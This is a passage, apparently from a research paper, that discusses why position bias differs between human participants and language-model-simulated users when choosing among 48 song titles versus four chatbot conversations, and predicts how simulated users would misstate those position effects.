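The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A list of 48 titles is long for a person, but a language model processes all of it in one pass. The titles also differ from one another, and each simulated listener had musical tastes to match them against. Four conversations with similar chatbots are harder to tell apart, and together they make a much longer text. People had to talk to all four chatbots, so they could not skip the later ones as they could skip songs. If so, position affects people most when they don't examine the whole list, and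 it affects models most when the options are hard to tell apart.

If that is right, simulated users would exaggerate the advantage of being the first of four chatbots and make the bottom of a long song chart look like a much better position than it is with human listeners.
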